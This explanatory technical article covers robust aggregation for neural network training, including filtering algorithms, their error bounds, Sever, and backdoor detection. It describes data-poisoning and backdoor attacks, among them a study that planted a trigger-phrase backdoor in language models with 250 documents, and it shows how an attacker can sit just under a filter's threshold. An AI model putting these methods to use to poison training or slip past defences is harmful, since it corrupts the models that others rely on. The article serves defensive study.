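# Filtering-based robust aggregation in neural network training: how it was first implemented and whether it holds up at scale

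## What does a robust aggregator do, and what makes one strong?

Robust aggregation combines many vectors into one when an adversary may have tampered with some of them. This matters in neural network training, where each step computes many proposed changes to the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and applies their mean. Anyone who controls a few of the proposals can shift the mean and so alter the trained network. A robust aggregator replaces the mean with a rule that limits how far the tampered vectors can move the result. The practical rules with the strongest guarantees come from robust statistics. Most of them work by filtering, which means repeatedly removing, or giving less weight to, the vectors that lie far out in the direction where the whole set is most spread out.

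### The averaging step

In stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, each step draws n examples at random from the training data. For each example i the trainer computes a gradient ∇Qᵢ(w), a vector with one coordinate per parameter that points the way in which the error on that example grows fastest. The trainer averages the gradients and moves the parameters w a short distance the opposite way:

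w(next) = w − η · (1/n) · [∇Q₁(w) + … + ∇Qₙ(w)]

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The number of coordinates, d, equals the number of parameters, which is in the millions or billions for modern networks.

Federated learning applies the same idea to data that stays with its owners. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes how each round works. A server sends the current model to n participants, called clients, from a larger pool. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and sends back the difference between its new parameters and the old ones. The server averages these updates and adds the result, scaled by a learning rate, to the model. Google used this method for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it for Siri's speech recognition. In 2021, deployed systems like these used only plain averaging to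 combine updates.

Plain averaging has no resistance to tampering. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this in one line. Suppose an attacker controls the last of n vectors, knows the other n − 1, and wants the mean to equal some vector U. The attacker sends

Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁),

and the sum of all n vectors is then nU. The same trick defeats any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights. Adding more honest vectors does not help, since the attacker only has to send a longer one.

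### Corruption, bias and variance

The problem starts with n honest vectors x₁, …, xₙ, each with d coordinates. An adversary reads all of them and replaces up to εn with vectors of its choice. The aggregator f receives the resulting ε-corrupted set Y, with no indication of which vectors are false. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, call this the strong contamination model. In Peter Huber's older, weaker model, the adversary can only add outliers and does not see the honest data first. Both models require ε to be below one half, because an adversary with half the vectors can present a second, equally plausible cluster, and no rule can determine which is honest.

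The bias of an aggregator is the largest distance, ‖f(Y) − μ‖, that the adversary can cause between its output and the mean μ of the honest vectors. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, take μ over all n original vectors. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, take it over only the vectors that the adversary left alone. For small ε the choice hardly matters here, because deleting a fraction ε of the vectors shifts their mean by at most a constant times the best achievable bias.

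How small the bias can be depends on how widely the honest vectors scatter. Their covariance matrix records this:

Σ = (1/n) · [(x₁ − μ)(x₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (xₙ − μ)(xₙ − μ)ᵀ]

The covariance matrix Σ of a set of d-dimensional vectors is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. For any unit vector v, vᵀΣv is the variance of the vectors along v. The largest variance along any direction is the top eigenvalue, written ‖Σ‖₂, and the direction that attains it is the top eigenvector.

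If a vector has two coordinates that each have variance 1 and vary independently, the variance is 1 in every direction, so the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is 1. If the two coordinates are always equal, the variance is 2 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 perpendicular to it, so the top eigenvalue is 2. With d coordinates that are always equal, it would be d. The total variance, which is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries and also the average squared distance of a vector from the mean, is the same whether the coordinates are independent or equal. Much of the disagreement over how good an aggregator is arises because some measure it against the top eigenvalue and others against the total variance.

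A robust aggregator needs a bound on the variance of the honest vectors. Without one, if one vector in a hundred lies extremely far from the rest, no rule can tell whether it is corrupted or is a rare honest vector that should pull the mean towards it.

### Who corrupts the vectors, and why

In federated learning, a malicious client can send the server any vector. In central training, one organisation holds all the data and computes every gradient itself, so an attacker can usually only plant bad examples in the training set, from which the trainer computes correct gradients. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) points out that this gives the attacker much less freedom. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so most vectors are not the gradient of any image.

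Data poisoning gives an attacker less freedom than sending arbitrary vectors, but it can still do serious harm. Bouaziz and colleagues searched for images whose gradients came as close as possible to a chosen malicious vector, and reduced an image classifier to random guessing with as little as 1% of the data points poisoned. Their attacker had unusual access, knowing the network's current parameters and making new images at every step, yet the image attacks were still weaker overall than attacks that sent vectors directly. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that data poisoning can reproduce every gradient attack in personalised federated learning, where each user gets their own model, provided the system carries a formal guarantee of learning honest users' models accurately. A bias bound that holds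 against arbitrary vectors also holds against the gradients of poisoned data, as long as ε covers the poisoned share of each batch.

Attackers also have different goals. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates availability attacks, which degrade a model on all inputs, from targeted and backdoor attacks, which leave most of its behaviour intact. Availability attacks are usually called "untargeted" in research on aggregation. A targeted attack changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor attack changes it whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a patch of pixels.

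An attacker can plant a backdoor with very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 250 poisoned documents. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and wrote normally without it. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

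Untargeted attacks on federated systems seem less dangerous when the fraction of malicious clients is realistic. Many papers assume that a quarter of clients are malicious, which Shejwalkar and colleagues point out would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. They simulated large systems in which 0.01% of clients were malicious and sent crafted updates. Accuracy under plain averaging fell but did not collapse, dropping from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, and from 83.4% to 73.4% on a set of handwritten characters. This is consistent with the one-line proof, which concerns a single round with the attacker present. A server that samples 100 clients per round from such a pool would meet a malicious one in about one round in a hundred. The worst-case theory matters more where attackers control a steady share of every batch.

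### Weak aggregators

The obvious fix is to treat each coordinate as a separate list of n numbers and summarise it with a statistic more robust than the mean. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each list. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the largest and of the smallest values and averages the rest. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) stresses that trimming chooses which vectors' values to discard in each coordinate without regard to the other coordinates, which turns out to be the weakness.

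For a single coordinate with variance at most 1, the unavoidable error is of order √ε. Bahng and Zhang (2026) give a two-point example in *Lecture 15*, lecture notes from MIT. Suppose a number equals 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise, so its mean is √ε and its variance is just under 1. An adversary who replaces the non-zero values with zeros leaves only zeros, which no rule can distinguish from honest data with mean 0. For ε = 0.1, the non-zero value is about 3.16 and the mean is about 0.32.

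With d independent coordinates of this kind, the top eigenvalue stays below 1, because no direction has more variance than a single coordinate. The honest mean is √ε in every coordinate, so its length is √(εd). The coordinate-wise median is zero even without an attack, since nine values in ten are zero in each coordinate. A trimmed mean that cuts a tenth from each end removes nearly all the non-zero values, so it also lands close to zero. Both miss the honest mean by about √(εd). The error in each coordinate is small and close to the best possible for one coordinate, but the combined error grows with √d.

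For normally distributed (Gaussian) vectors, the error in each coordinate is smaller, of order ε, but it adds up in the same way, to ε√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the vectors, does not work one coordinate at a time, but *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) also reports an error of order ε√d for it on Gaussian data. When the only assumption is a bounded top eigenvalue σ², Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, give σ√(εd) as the smallest worst-case error, up to constants, for all three rules.

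Discarding vectors that are too long does not remove the √d factor either. An honest Gaussian vector with unit variance in each coordinate lies about √d from the mean, so the cut-off must be at least that large. Corrupted vectors can then all lie just inside the cut-off in the same direction and shift the mean by about ε√d.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one whole vector. If f of the n vectors may be corrupted, Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the one with the lowest score. The proof holds only if the true gradient is longer than η(n, f) · √d · σ, where σ is the spread of a single coordinate and η(n, f) is a factor that depends on n and f. For 100 vectors with 10 corrupted, that factor is about 21, so with a million coordinates the gradient would have to be about 20,000 times as long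 as the noise in one coordinate. Krum is inaccurate even without an attacker, because it returns a single input vector and an honest vector is already about √d · σ away from the mean.

MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring vectors instead of keeping only one, and practitioners prefer it. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that it is robust. Their coefficient is the worst-case ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the honest vectors. With a tenth of the vectors corrupted, it is at most about 6.6 for Krum and 2.6 for the version of MultiKrum that averages n − f vectors. These constants are small, but the total variance grows with the number of coordinates. A million independent coordinates of unit variance have a total variance of a million, so the MultiKrum bound permits an error of roughly 1,600.

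The same choice of measure explains why two papers seem to disagree about the trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proved its error rate "order-optimal", while Zhu and colleagues call the rate far from optimal in its dependence on the dimension d. The 2018 analysis assumes a bound on the total variance and includes that bound in a constant. For noise with unit variance in each coordinate, the square root of the total variance is √d, so the constant depends on the dimension.

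### The strong bound

Lee and colleagues put both classes of aggregator into one inequality:

‖f(Y) − μ‖ ≤ β · √‖Σ‖₂

The factor β grows with √d for a weak aggregator and does not depend on d for a strong one. In terms of the corrupted fraction ε, the weak bound is of order √(εd) · √‖Σ‖₂ and the strong bound is of order √ε · √‖Σ‖₂. No rule that assumes only a limit on the top eigenvalue can improve on the order of the strong bound, because the two-point example already forces an error of √ε in one coordinate.

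The gap between the weak and strong bounds is already wide for a network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards. If the top eigenvalue is 1 and ε = 0.1, then, ignoring constants, the weak bound is √(0.1 × 1,000,000), or about 316, and the strong bound is √0.1, or about 0.32. The ratio between them is √d, which is 1,000 here and would exceed 31,000 at a billion parameters.

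A strong aggregator achieves the smaller figure by checking all directions, not only the d coordinate axes. If corrupted vectors all shift a million coordinates slightly in the same way, they look ordinary in each coordinate but lie far out along a single diagonal direction.

The factor β is independent of d, but the whole bound may not be. The multiplier √‖Σ‖₂ is a property of the honest vectors, and Choudhary and colleagues note that it may itself depend on d. This can happen when coordinates vary together, or when there are fewer vectors than coordinates, as is normal in neural network training. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) gives the error from corruption in the same form, as the square root of the product of the top eigenvalue and the corrupted fraction. The figure of 0.32 therefore holds only while the top eigenvalue stays near 1.

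The classical strong estimator is the Tukey median. A point's depth is the smallest share of the vectors on either side of any flat boundary through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) proves that on Gaussian data, with enough samples and ε below one sixth, its error is of order ε in any dimension. For honest vectors assumed only to have a covariance with a bounded top eigenvalue, Diakonikolas and Kane describe a related estimator that takes a trimmed mean along each of a huge number of directions, reconciles the results, and reaches the optimal error of σ√ε.

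Neither is usable for training. Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in d. The many-directions method also needs exponentially many directions in d, and 2ᵈ already has 31 digits at 100 coordinates.

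## How does filtering find corrupted vectors?

Before 2016, the only known methods that avoided the √d factor took exponential time. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, the opening chapter of Diakonikolas and Kane's textbook *Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2023), reports that the conventional wisdom was that some of these problems had no efficient solution. Two groups then independently found efficient algorithms. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, by Ilias Diakonikolas and five co-authors, introduced filtering and gave error bounds for Gaussian data that do not depend on d. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, used a different algorithm whose error grows only with √(log d). For a million coordinates, √(log d) is about 3.7, while √d is 1,000.

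Both groups relied on the observation that corrupted vectors can move the mean far only if many of them are displaced in the same direction, which increases the variance along that direction. An algorithm can look for this increase without knowing which vectors caused it.

### The steps

The filter takes the n vectors, the corrupted fraction ε and a threshold ξ. The threshold is a multiple of the honest vectors' top eigenvalue, so the user needs an estimate of that eigenvalue in advance. Choudhary and colleagues report multiples of √20 (about 4.5) and 9 from earlier work. The filter then repeats five steps:

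1. Compute the mean m of the remaining vectors.
2. Compute their covariance matrix, its top eigenvalue and its top eigenvector v.
3. If the top eigenvalue is at most ξ, stop and return m.
4. Otherwise give each vector yᵢ the score τᵢ = (v · (yᵢ − m))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Remove high-scoring vectors, or reduce their weight, and return to step 1.

The average score equals the top eigenvalue because both are the variance along v. If that variance is far larger than the honest vectors could produce, corrupted vectors must account for most of the total score.

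The direction v comes from the data and need not line up with any coordinate. For example, if each of a million coordinates has variance 1, a shift of 0.02 in all of them is a shift of 0.02 × √1,000,000 = 20 standard deviations along the diagonal.

### Why a cap on the variance caps the error

Suppose the honest vectors have mean μ and variance σ² along v, and an attacker places a fraction ε of all the vectors at distance z from μ along v. This shifts the mean of the whole set by εz, to μ + εz·v.

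Measured from the shifted mean, the corrupted group sits at (1−ε)z and the honest group is centred at −εz. The separation of the two groups therefore contributes

ε · (1−ε)²z² + (1−ε) · ε²z² = ε(1−ε)z²

to the variance along v. The honest vectors' own scatter contributes (1−ε)σ². The shift grows in proportion to z and the variance in proportion to z², so a large shift always leaves a larger trace in the variance.

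When the filter stops, no direction has variance above ξ. Hence ε(1−ε)z² ≤ ξ, which gives

shift = εz ≤ √(εξ / (1−ε)).

The number of coordinates does not appear in this bound. Nor do the corrupted vectors have to share a single location. Write H for the honest vectors that remain and C for the corrupted ones. The covariance matrix of the whole set is

(1−ε)Σ_H + εΣ_C + ε(1−ε)(μ_H − μ_C)(μ_H − μ_C)ᵀ.

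If the corrupted vectors scatter around their own mean, the term εΣ_C can only add variance, so the bound holds with z as the distance between the two group means. Lai and colleagues use this identity for their algorithm, and the textbook's second chapter, *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, derives its central lemma from it.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 vectors are honest, with variance 1 in every direction, the other 10 are corrupted, and the threshold is 9.

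If the attacker places the ten corrupted vectors at z = 20, the mean moves by 2 and the variance along v is 0.9 + 0.09 × 400 = 36.9. This exceeds 9, so the filter computes scores. Each corrupted vector is 18 from the shifted mean, so it scores 18² = 324. An honest vector scores 1 + 2² = 5 on average. If the filter cuts each vector's weight in proportion to its score, with the highest scorers losing all of theirs, one round removes the corrupted vectors and about 1.5% of the honest vectors' weight. The variance falls back to around 1, and the filter returns a mean close to the honest one.

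If the attacker chooses z ≈ 9.5, the variance is 0.9 + 0.09 × 90 = 9. The filter stops at once and keeps all ten corrupted vectors, and the mean moves by about 0.95. The formula gives a slightly higher limit, √(0.1 × 9 / 0.9) = 1, because it leaves out the honest vectors' contribution to the variance.

An attacker who knows the threshold can always do this much damage. Lowering the threshold to √20 would reduce the largest safe distance to about 6.3 and the shift to 0.63. For comparison, the unavoidable error at ε = 0.1 is of order √0.1, or 0.32. But the threshold cannot go much lower, because the filter would discard honest vectors. Choudhary and colleagues point out that about 27% of Gaussian values lie between one and two standard deviations from the mean, so a filter that removes values in this range introduces error even when nobody attacks.

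### Harmless vectors and decoys

No method, including filtering, can find every corrupted vector. In high dimensions, an attacker can place vectors in random directions at the same distance from the mean as honest ones, where they may be statistically indistinguishable from honest data. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* argues that missing these vectors does not matter because they largely cancel out, so filtering only needs to remove what the paper calls "consequential outliers".

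In the example, suppose the ten corrupted vectors still lie at distance 20 but in ten perpendicular directions. Each moves the mean by 0.2, and together they move it by 0.2 × √10, or about 0.63. This is less than a third of the shift they cause when they line up, and it is within the cap of 1. The top eigenvalue is about 4.9, so the filter accepts all ten.

Decoys are a more serious difficulty, because the top eigenvector gives the direction of largest variance, which may not be the direction in which the mean has moved. Lai and colleagues describe an attacker who places a tenth of the corrupted vectors in two opposite clusters, far out on either side of the mean. These clusters cancel out in the mean but dominate the variance. The other nine tenths sit closer in, at a single point in a perpendicular direction, and shift the mean.

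Lai and colleagues deal with decoys by halving the number of dimensions again and again:

- They first discard every vector farther than a multiple of √d from the coordinate-wise median. This limits the total variance that the corrupted vectors can add.
- With a limited total, the attacker cannot raise the variance much in more than half of the directions. In the half with the smallest variance, the plain mean is already accurate, and the algorithm keeps it.
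- The algorithm then repeats the procedure in the other half, until one direction remains and the median suffices.

A million coordinates take about 20 halvings. The method introduces a dependence on √(log d), so it does not quite qualify as "strong" under a strict definition.

Decoys receive the highest scores, so the filter discards them. Each decoy also uses up one of the attacker's εn vectors. After they are removed, the next round finds a new top eigenvector, which is why Lee and colleagues stress that the filter must recompute the eigenvector in every round. If five corrupted vectors lie at distance 20 in one direction and five at distance 15 in a perpendicular one, the second group scores no higher than typical honest vectors in the first round. Once the first group is gone, the variance along the second direction is still about 12, and another round removes the second group.

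### What the filter costs the honest vectors

Any filter that removes enough corrupted vectors will also remove some honest ones. A 2009 method for learning linear separators from maliciously corrupted data also projected the data onto the top eigenvector, but it removed only points that were certain to be outliers. Diakonikolas and Kane note that its error therefore grew with the logarithm of the dimension. Filtering aims only to remove, on average, at least as many corrupted vectors as honest ones in each round.

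The proof needs only one inequality, that the total score of all the vectors is at least twice the total score of the honest ones. In the example at z = 20, the total is 3,690, of which the honest vectors account for 450, so the condition holds easily. Randomised filtering then removes each vector with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. In the example, this removes all ten corrupted vectors and, on average, between one and two honest ones.

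Over many rounds, the filter could still remove many honest vectors by chance. To bound this loss, *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* tracks the number of corrupted vectors still present plus the number of honest vectors removed so far. This total starts at no more than εn. It falls by one when the filter removes a corrupted vector and rises by one when it removes an honest vector, so by the inequality it does not rise on average. Since the total is also never negative, the probability that it ever exceeds 3εn is at most one third. With probability at least two thirds, the filter therefore keeps nearly all the honest vectors until it stops. It must stop eventually because each round removes at least the highest-scoring vector. The proof assumes ε is below 1/12.

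There are several ways to carry out the removal:

- The filter can draw one random cut-off and remove every vector that scores above it.
- It can decide on each vector independently, which makes the chance of failure shrink exponentially with εn.
- It can multiply each vector's weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max instead of removing anything.

Reweighting makes the argument deterministic. The honest vectors never lose more total weight than the corrupted ones, which start with only a share ε, so the honest vectors lose at most ε. However, reweighting can take up to εn rounds. In experiments on real datasets with a constant fraction of poisoned data, randomised filtering usually finished in a few rounds.

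The choice of score affects how many honest vectors the filter removes. Lee and colleagues give a version that uses the distance along v without squaring it. In the example, if the honest vectors are Gaussian, each corrupted vector would then score 18 and an honest one would score about 2 on average. One round would remove about ten honest vectors along with the ten corrupted ones.

When the threshold is close to the honest variance, filtering by squared scores can remove more honest vectors than corrupted ones. This would happen in the example if the top eigenvalue were 1.5, because the 90 honest vectors would then account for at least 60% of the total score. The textbook's general-purpose filter therefore sets every score to zero except the εn highest. The most accurate guarantees on Gaussian data need this refinement because they require a threshold just above the honest variance. When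 the threshold is several times the honest variance, the plain squared scores are enough.

### Stability

The comparison so far has been between the filter's output and the mean of the honest vectors that remain. But the attacker also chose which honest vectors to replace, and could have shifted that mean by picking them all from one side of it. A condition called stability limits how far such deletions can shift the mean.

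Let S be the original honest set with mean μ, rescaled so that its variance is about 1. For given numbers ε and δ, the set is (ε, δ)-stable if the following holds for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1−ε of S:

- the average of v · (x − μ) over S′ is at most δ in absolute value;
- the average of (v · (x − μ))² over S′ is within δ²/ε of 1.

A set of honest vectors is stable if deleting any fraction ε of them moves their mean by at most δ and their variance in any direction by at most δ²/ε. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* proves that if the honest vectors are stable and the covariance of the corrupted set has a top eigenvalue of at most 1 + λ, the corrupted set's mean lies within a constant times δ + √(ελ) of μ. The δ term accounts for the error from deleted vectors, and the √(ελ) term accounts for the error from added ones.

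The covariance identity also shows how large δ has to be. If the honest vectors have variance at most σ² in every direction, deleting a fraction ε of them moves their mean by at most σ√(ε/(1−ε)), which is 0.33 when ε = 0.1 and σ = 1. In the running example, an attacker who both deletes and adds vectors can therefore cause a bias of at most 1.33, provided the filter removes no honest vectors.

How small δ can be depends on the tails of the distribution. For Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in every direction, δ is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), and Diakonikolas and Kane give the required number of vectors as order d/ε². When the only assumption is a bounded top eigenvalue, δ is of order √ε and the required number is of order d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The second condition then only requires the variance to stay below some fixed level, since δ²/ε is a constant. The 2016 filtering paper covered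 Gaussians and a few other specific families. A 2017 follow-up extended the method to this broader class, which is the relevant one for gradients because their distribution is unknown. Both sample sizes grow with d, but a training step usually averages far fewer vectors than the network has parameters.

If the covariance is assumed only to have a bounded top eigenvalue, a sample may contain a rare vector so long that the full set is not stable. The theory therefore requires only that some subset containing a fraction 1−ε of the honest vectors be stable, and treats the rest as corrupted.

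Some condition of this kind is necessary, as an example from Diakonikolas and Kane shows. Suppose a distribution on the number line has mean x and produces the value x with probability ε, while all other values are so spread out that none ever repeats. Without an attacker, the mean is easy to find because it is the only value that appears more than once. An attacker who can replace a fraction ε of the data can delete every copy of x, leaving no trace of the mean. Stability excludes such distributions because deleting a small fraction of the data would change the mean too much.

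### The no-regret and sum-of-squares variants

Filtering is one of several ways to reach the strong bound. The 2016 paper also described a method based on convex programming, which searches directly for weights that lower the top eigenvalue. It runs in polynomial time but depends on the ellipsoid algorithm, a general-purpose optimiser that is very slow in practice. Choudhary and colleagues present filtering and two later alternatives as versions of the same loop that handle outliers differently.

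The no-regret algorithm, whose name comes from online learning, reduces the weights more gently. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the algorithm first discards any vector that lies unusually far from more than 2εn of the others. In each round it then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηετᵢ/(2σ²d), where η is a step size between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights so that they add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/((1−ε)n). This cap keeps the weight spread over at least (1−ε)n vectors, so a small group cannot dominate the average.

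The sum-of-squares method produces its estimate without scoring vectors. It treats the clean data as an unknown that must agree with the received data on (1−ε)n vectors and have variance at most nine times the honest top eigenvalue in every direction. Checking every choice of (1−ε)n vectors would take exponential time, so the method solves a relaxed version of these constraints as a large convex optimisation problem and takes the estimate from the solution.

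The table compares the three methods. The breakdown point is the largest fraction of corrupted vectors that a method can withstand before its error becomes unlimited. The breakdown points come from Zhu and colleagues. The running times come from Choudhary and colleagues and leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Worst-case bias | Breakdown point | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
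| Filtering | √ε · √‖Σ‖₂ | 1/2 | εn · d³ |
| No-regret | √ε · √‖Σ‖₂ | 1/3 | (n + d³) · d |
| Sum-of-squares | √ε · √‖Σ‖₂ | none stated | polynomial in n and d |

For filtering, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues is proportional to σ√ε/(1−2ε). The bound becomes infinite only at the breakdown point, ε = 1/2, but it is large well before that. Leaving out the constant, it is 0.4σ at ε = 0.1 and 6.7σ at ε = 0.45. The textbook's proofs only cover ε up to 1/12, although one of its exercises asks readers to show that a more careful filter can approach one half on Gaussian data. Zhu and colleagues are inconsistent about the breakdown point of the no-regret algorithm. The figure of one third fits the constant in their main text, but the error bound in their appendix becomes infinite at about one sixth.

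Filtering takes at most about 2εn rounds, and each round computes all the eigenvectors of a d-by-d matrix, which takes about d³ operations. Zhu and colleagues state a longer running time, with n² in place of n. According to the figures in the table, the no-regret algorithm is faster only if there are more corrupted vectors than coordinates, which does not happen in neural network training. With 100 vectors of 1,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, filtering needs on the order of 10¹⁰ operations and the no-regret algorithm 10¹². Filtering became the usual choice in practice, but at a million coordinates a single round would take about 10¹⁸ operations, unless the implementation finds the top eigenvector with fewer operations.

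## What did the first implementations show before neural networks?

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published the first working filter in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017). It ran on a laptop, on vectors of at most 400 coordinates. The same paper extended the error bound to any distribution whose covariance has a bounded top eigenvalue. They presented the filter as an answer to Peter Huber, who had complained in 1997 that the robust methods of the time could not handle even a medium-sized regression problem, with about 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

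### From a proof to a program

For Gaussian data, the filter uses a tail test to select which vectors to remove. It projects the vectors onto the top eigenvector, searches for a distance beyond which there are more vectors than clean data would produce, and removes everything farther out. A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios because many of its steps were too conservative.

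The constants in the 2017 version still make the filter cautious about removing vectors. For data with variance 1, the test allows at least 8·exp(−T²/2) of the vectors to lie farther than T + δ from the mean, where δ = 3√(ε(s − 1)) and s is the top eigenvalue. Suppose 90 of 100 vectors are honest and the ten corrupted ones sit together at distance 4 from the honest mean. Then s is 2.34, δ is about 1.1, and the corrupted vectors lie 3.6 from the shifted mean. The test can only catch them if T is at most 2.5, but it then allows at least 35% of the vectors to lie beyond the cutoff, although only about 1% of Gaussian values lie more than 2.5 from their mean. The filter therefore keeps all ten, and the mean stays 0.4 away from the honest one.

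Two changes made the filter work in practice. First, it measured distances along the eigenvector from the median instead of the mean, which the corrupted vectors had already moved. In the example, the median is off by only about 0.14. Second, a binary search adjusted one constant in the tail test until the test removed between 0.5εn and 1.5εn vectors. This search greatly improved accuracy, but the cut-off then came from the user's estimate of ε instead of from the theorem.

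In the main test, nine tenths of the vectors came from a Gaussian with 100 to 400 coordinates and one tenth from a noise distribution. Four simple estimators had errors that grew with the dimension:

- the plain mean;
- the geometric median;
- the mean after discarding far-off points;
- RANSAC, which works from many random subsamples.

The filter's error was almost identical to that of the mean of the honest vectors alone. The dimension-halving algorithm of Lai, Rao and Vempala was slightly less accurate. The gap between the two algorithms was wider in estimating the covariance matrix of vectors with up to 100 coordinates. The filter's error exceeded the no-attack level by about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions, while the halving algorithm's error exceeded it by 0.1 to 2.

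The test used 1,000 vectors per coordinate, or 400,000 vectors at 400 coordinates. In neural network training, coordinates outnumber vectors instead.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also tried the filter on genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans. An earlier study had shown that plotting these people along the two directions of greatest variance roughly reproduces the map of Europe. Adding noise points to a 20-coordinate version of the data destroyed the map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also removed some of the real people's data, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people came from Turkey, so they looked like outliers.

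Later implementations for neural networks, starting with one for federated learning in 2023, kept the loop of computing an eigenvector, applying a threshold and removing points. They used the bounded-variance version of the filter, which does not need a tail test.

### Sever: filtering after the model is fitted

The 2017 code estimated means and covariances but did not train a model. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, brought the filter into training by treating each example's gradient as a vector to score. Sever wraps around an ordinary training algorithm:

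1. Train the model on all the remaining examples until it converges.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the fitted parameters.
3. Run one round of the filter on these gradients.
4. If the filter removes any examples, return to step 1. Otherwise, stop and return the model.

Sever relies on training stopping where the average gradient is close to zero. If corrupted examples have pulled the model away from where the honest ones alone would put it, the honest gradients have a non-zero mean g, which the corrupted gradients must cancel. When a tenth of the examples are corrupted, the corrupted gradients have mean −9g. The two means are then 10‖g‖ apart, which adds 0.09 × 100‖g‖² = 9‖g‖² to the variance. With a threshold of 9, the model can pass the filter only if ‖g‖ is at most 1, the same limit as for any other set of vectors with this corruption rate and threshold.

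The general theorem states that Sever finds parameters at which the true gradient has length of order σ√ε, plus any error the training algorithm leaves. This requires the honest gradients to have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every parameter setting that training could reach. A small gradient guarantees a model close to the best one for convex problems, which have no misleading local minima, but it does not guarantee a good model for a neural network.

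Diakonikolas and colleagues also analysed a version that filters at every step of gradient descent, and gave two reasons for filtering only after the model is fitted. A round of filtering takes more computation than a step of gradient descent, and if removed examples stay removed, few later rounds remove anything.

Both arguments assume a fixed training set. In federated learning, a client sends a new vector each round and can be honest in one round and malicious in the next, so the server has to filter every round. The server can also compare only that round's vectors, while Sever compares the gradients of the whole dataset at a single setting of the parameters. But Sever must retrain the model after every removal, which takes little computation for a linear model and a lot for a large network.

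The version of Sever used in the experiments was simpler than the one in the theorem. It removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in a fixed number of rounds, without a threshold or a random cut-off. It computed only the top eigenvector, using a standard routine that worked from the n-by-d matrix of gradients.

In one experiment, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on linear regression, using drug-discovery data with 410 features. They designed outliers to push the fitted model towards predicting zero for everything. The mean squared error was 1.23 on clean data. With 10% outliers, it was 1.42 using Sever and between 1.51 and 2.33 using six alternatives. These included removing nothing, RANSAC, and removing the examples with the largest errors or gradients. Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing because they mainly discarded good examples.

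Another experiment trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, to detect spam among emails from the energy company Enron. The data had 5,116 features, more than the number of training emails (4,137). The error rate was 3% on clean data. With 1% outliers, Sever's error was at most 7.34% across all the attacks tried, while the alternatives had errors of 13.43% to 20.48%.

With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53% because it missed some outliers in the early rounds. The classifier already classified these outliers correctly, so their gradients were zero and they received low scores. Once Sever had removed the other outliers and retrained, the remaining ones became misclassified and their scores rose. This made six of the 48 attacks more effective, and a third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less on all six.

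Sever needs the honest gradients to have a small top eigenvalue. This appeared to hold on the datasets tested, but Diakonikolas and colleagues noted that real data often has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Later aggregators still scored gradients but filtered at every step, a variant the Sever paper had left to an appendix.

### Spectral signatures: filtering what a network has learned

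Sever's experiments used only linear models. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) adapted the filter to deep networks by changing what it scores. They wanted to find training images that plant a backdoor. For example, an attacker can alter one pixel in some pictures of cars and label them as cats, so that the trained network classifies any car with that pixel as a cat. They found that earlier robust training methods, including Sever, could not reliably detect such images. A likely reason is that a large network fits poisoned and clean images equally well, leaving both with gradients near zero.

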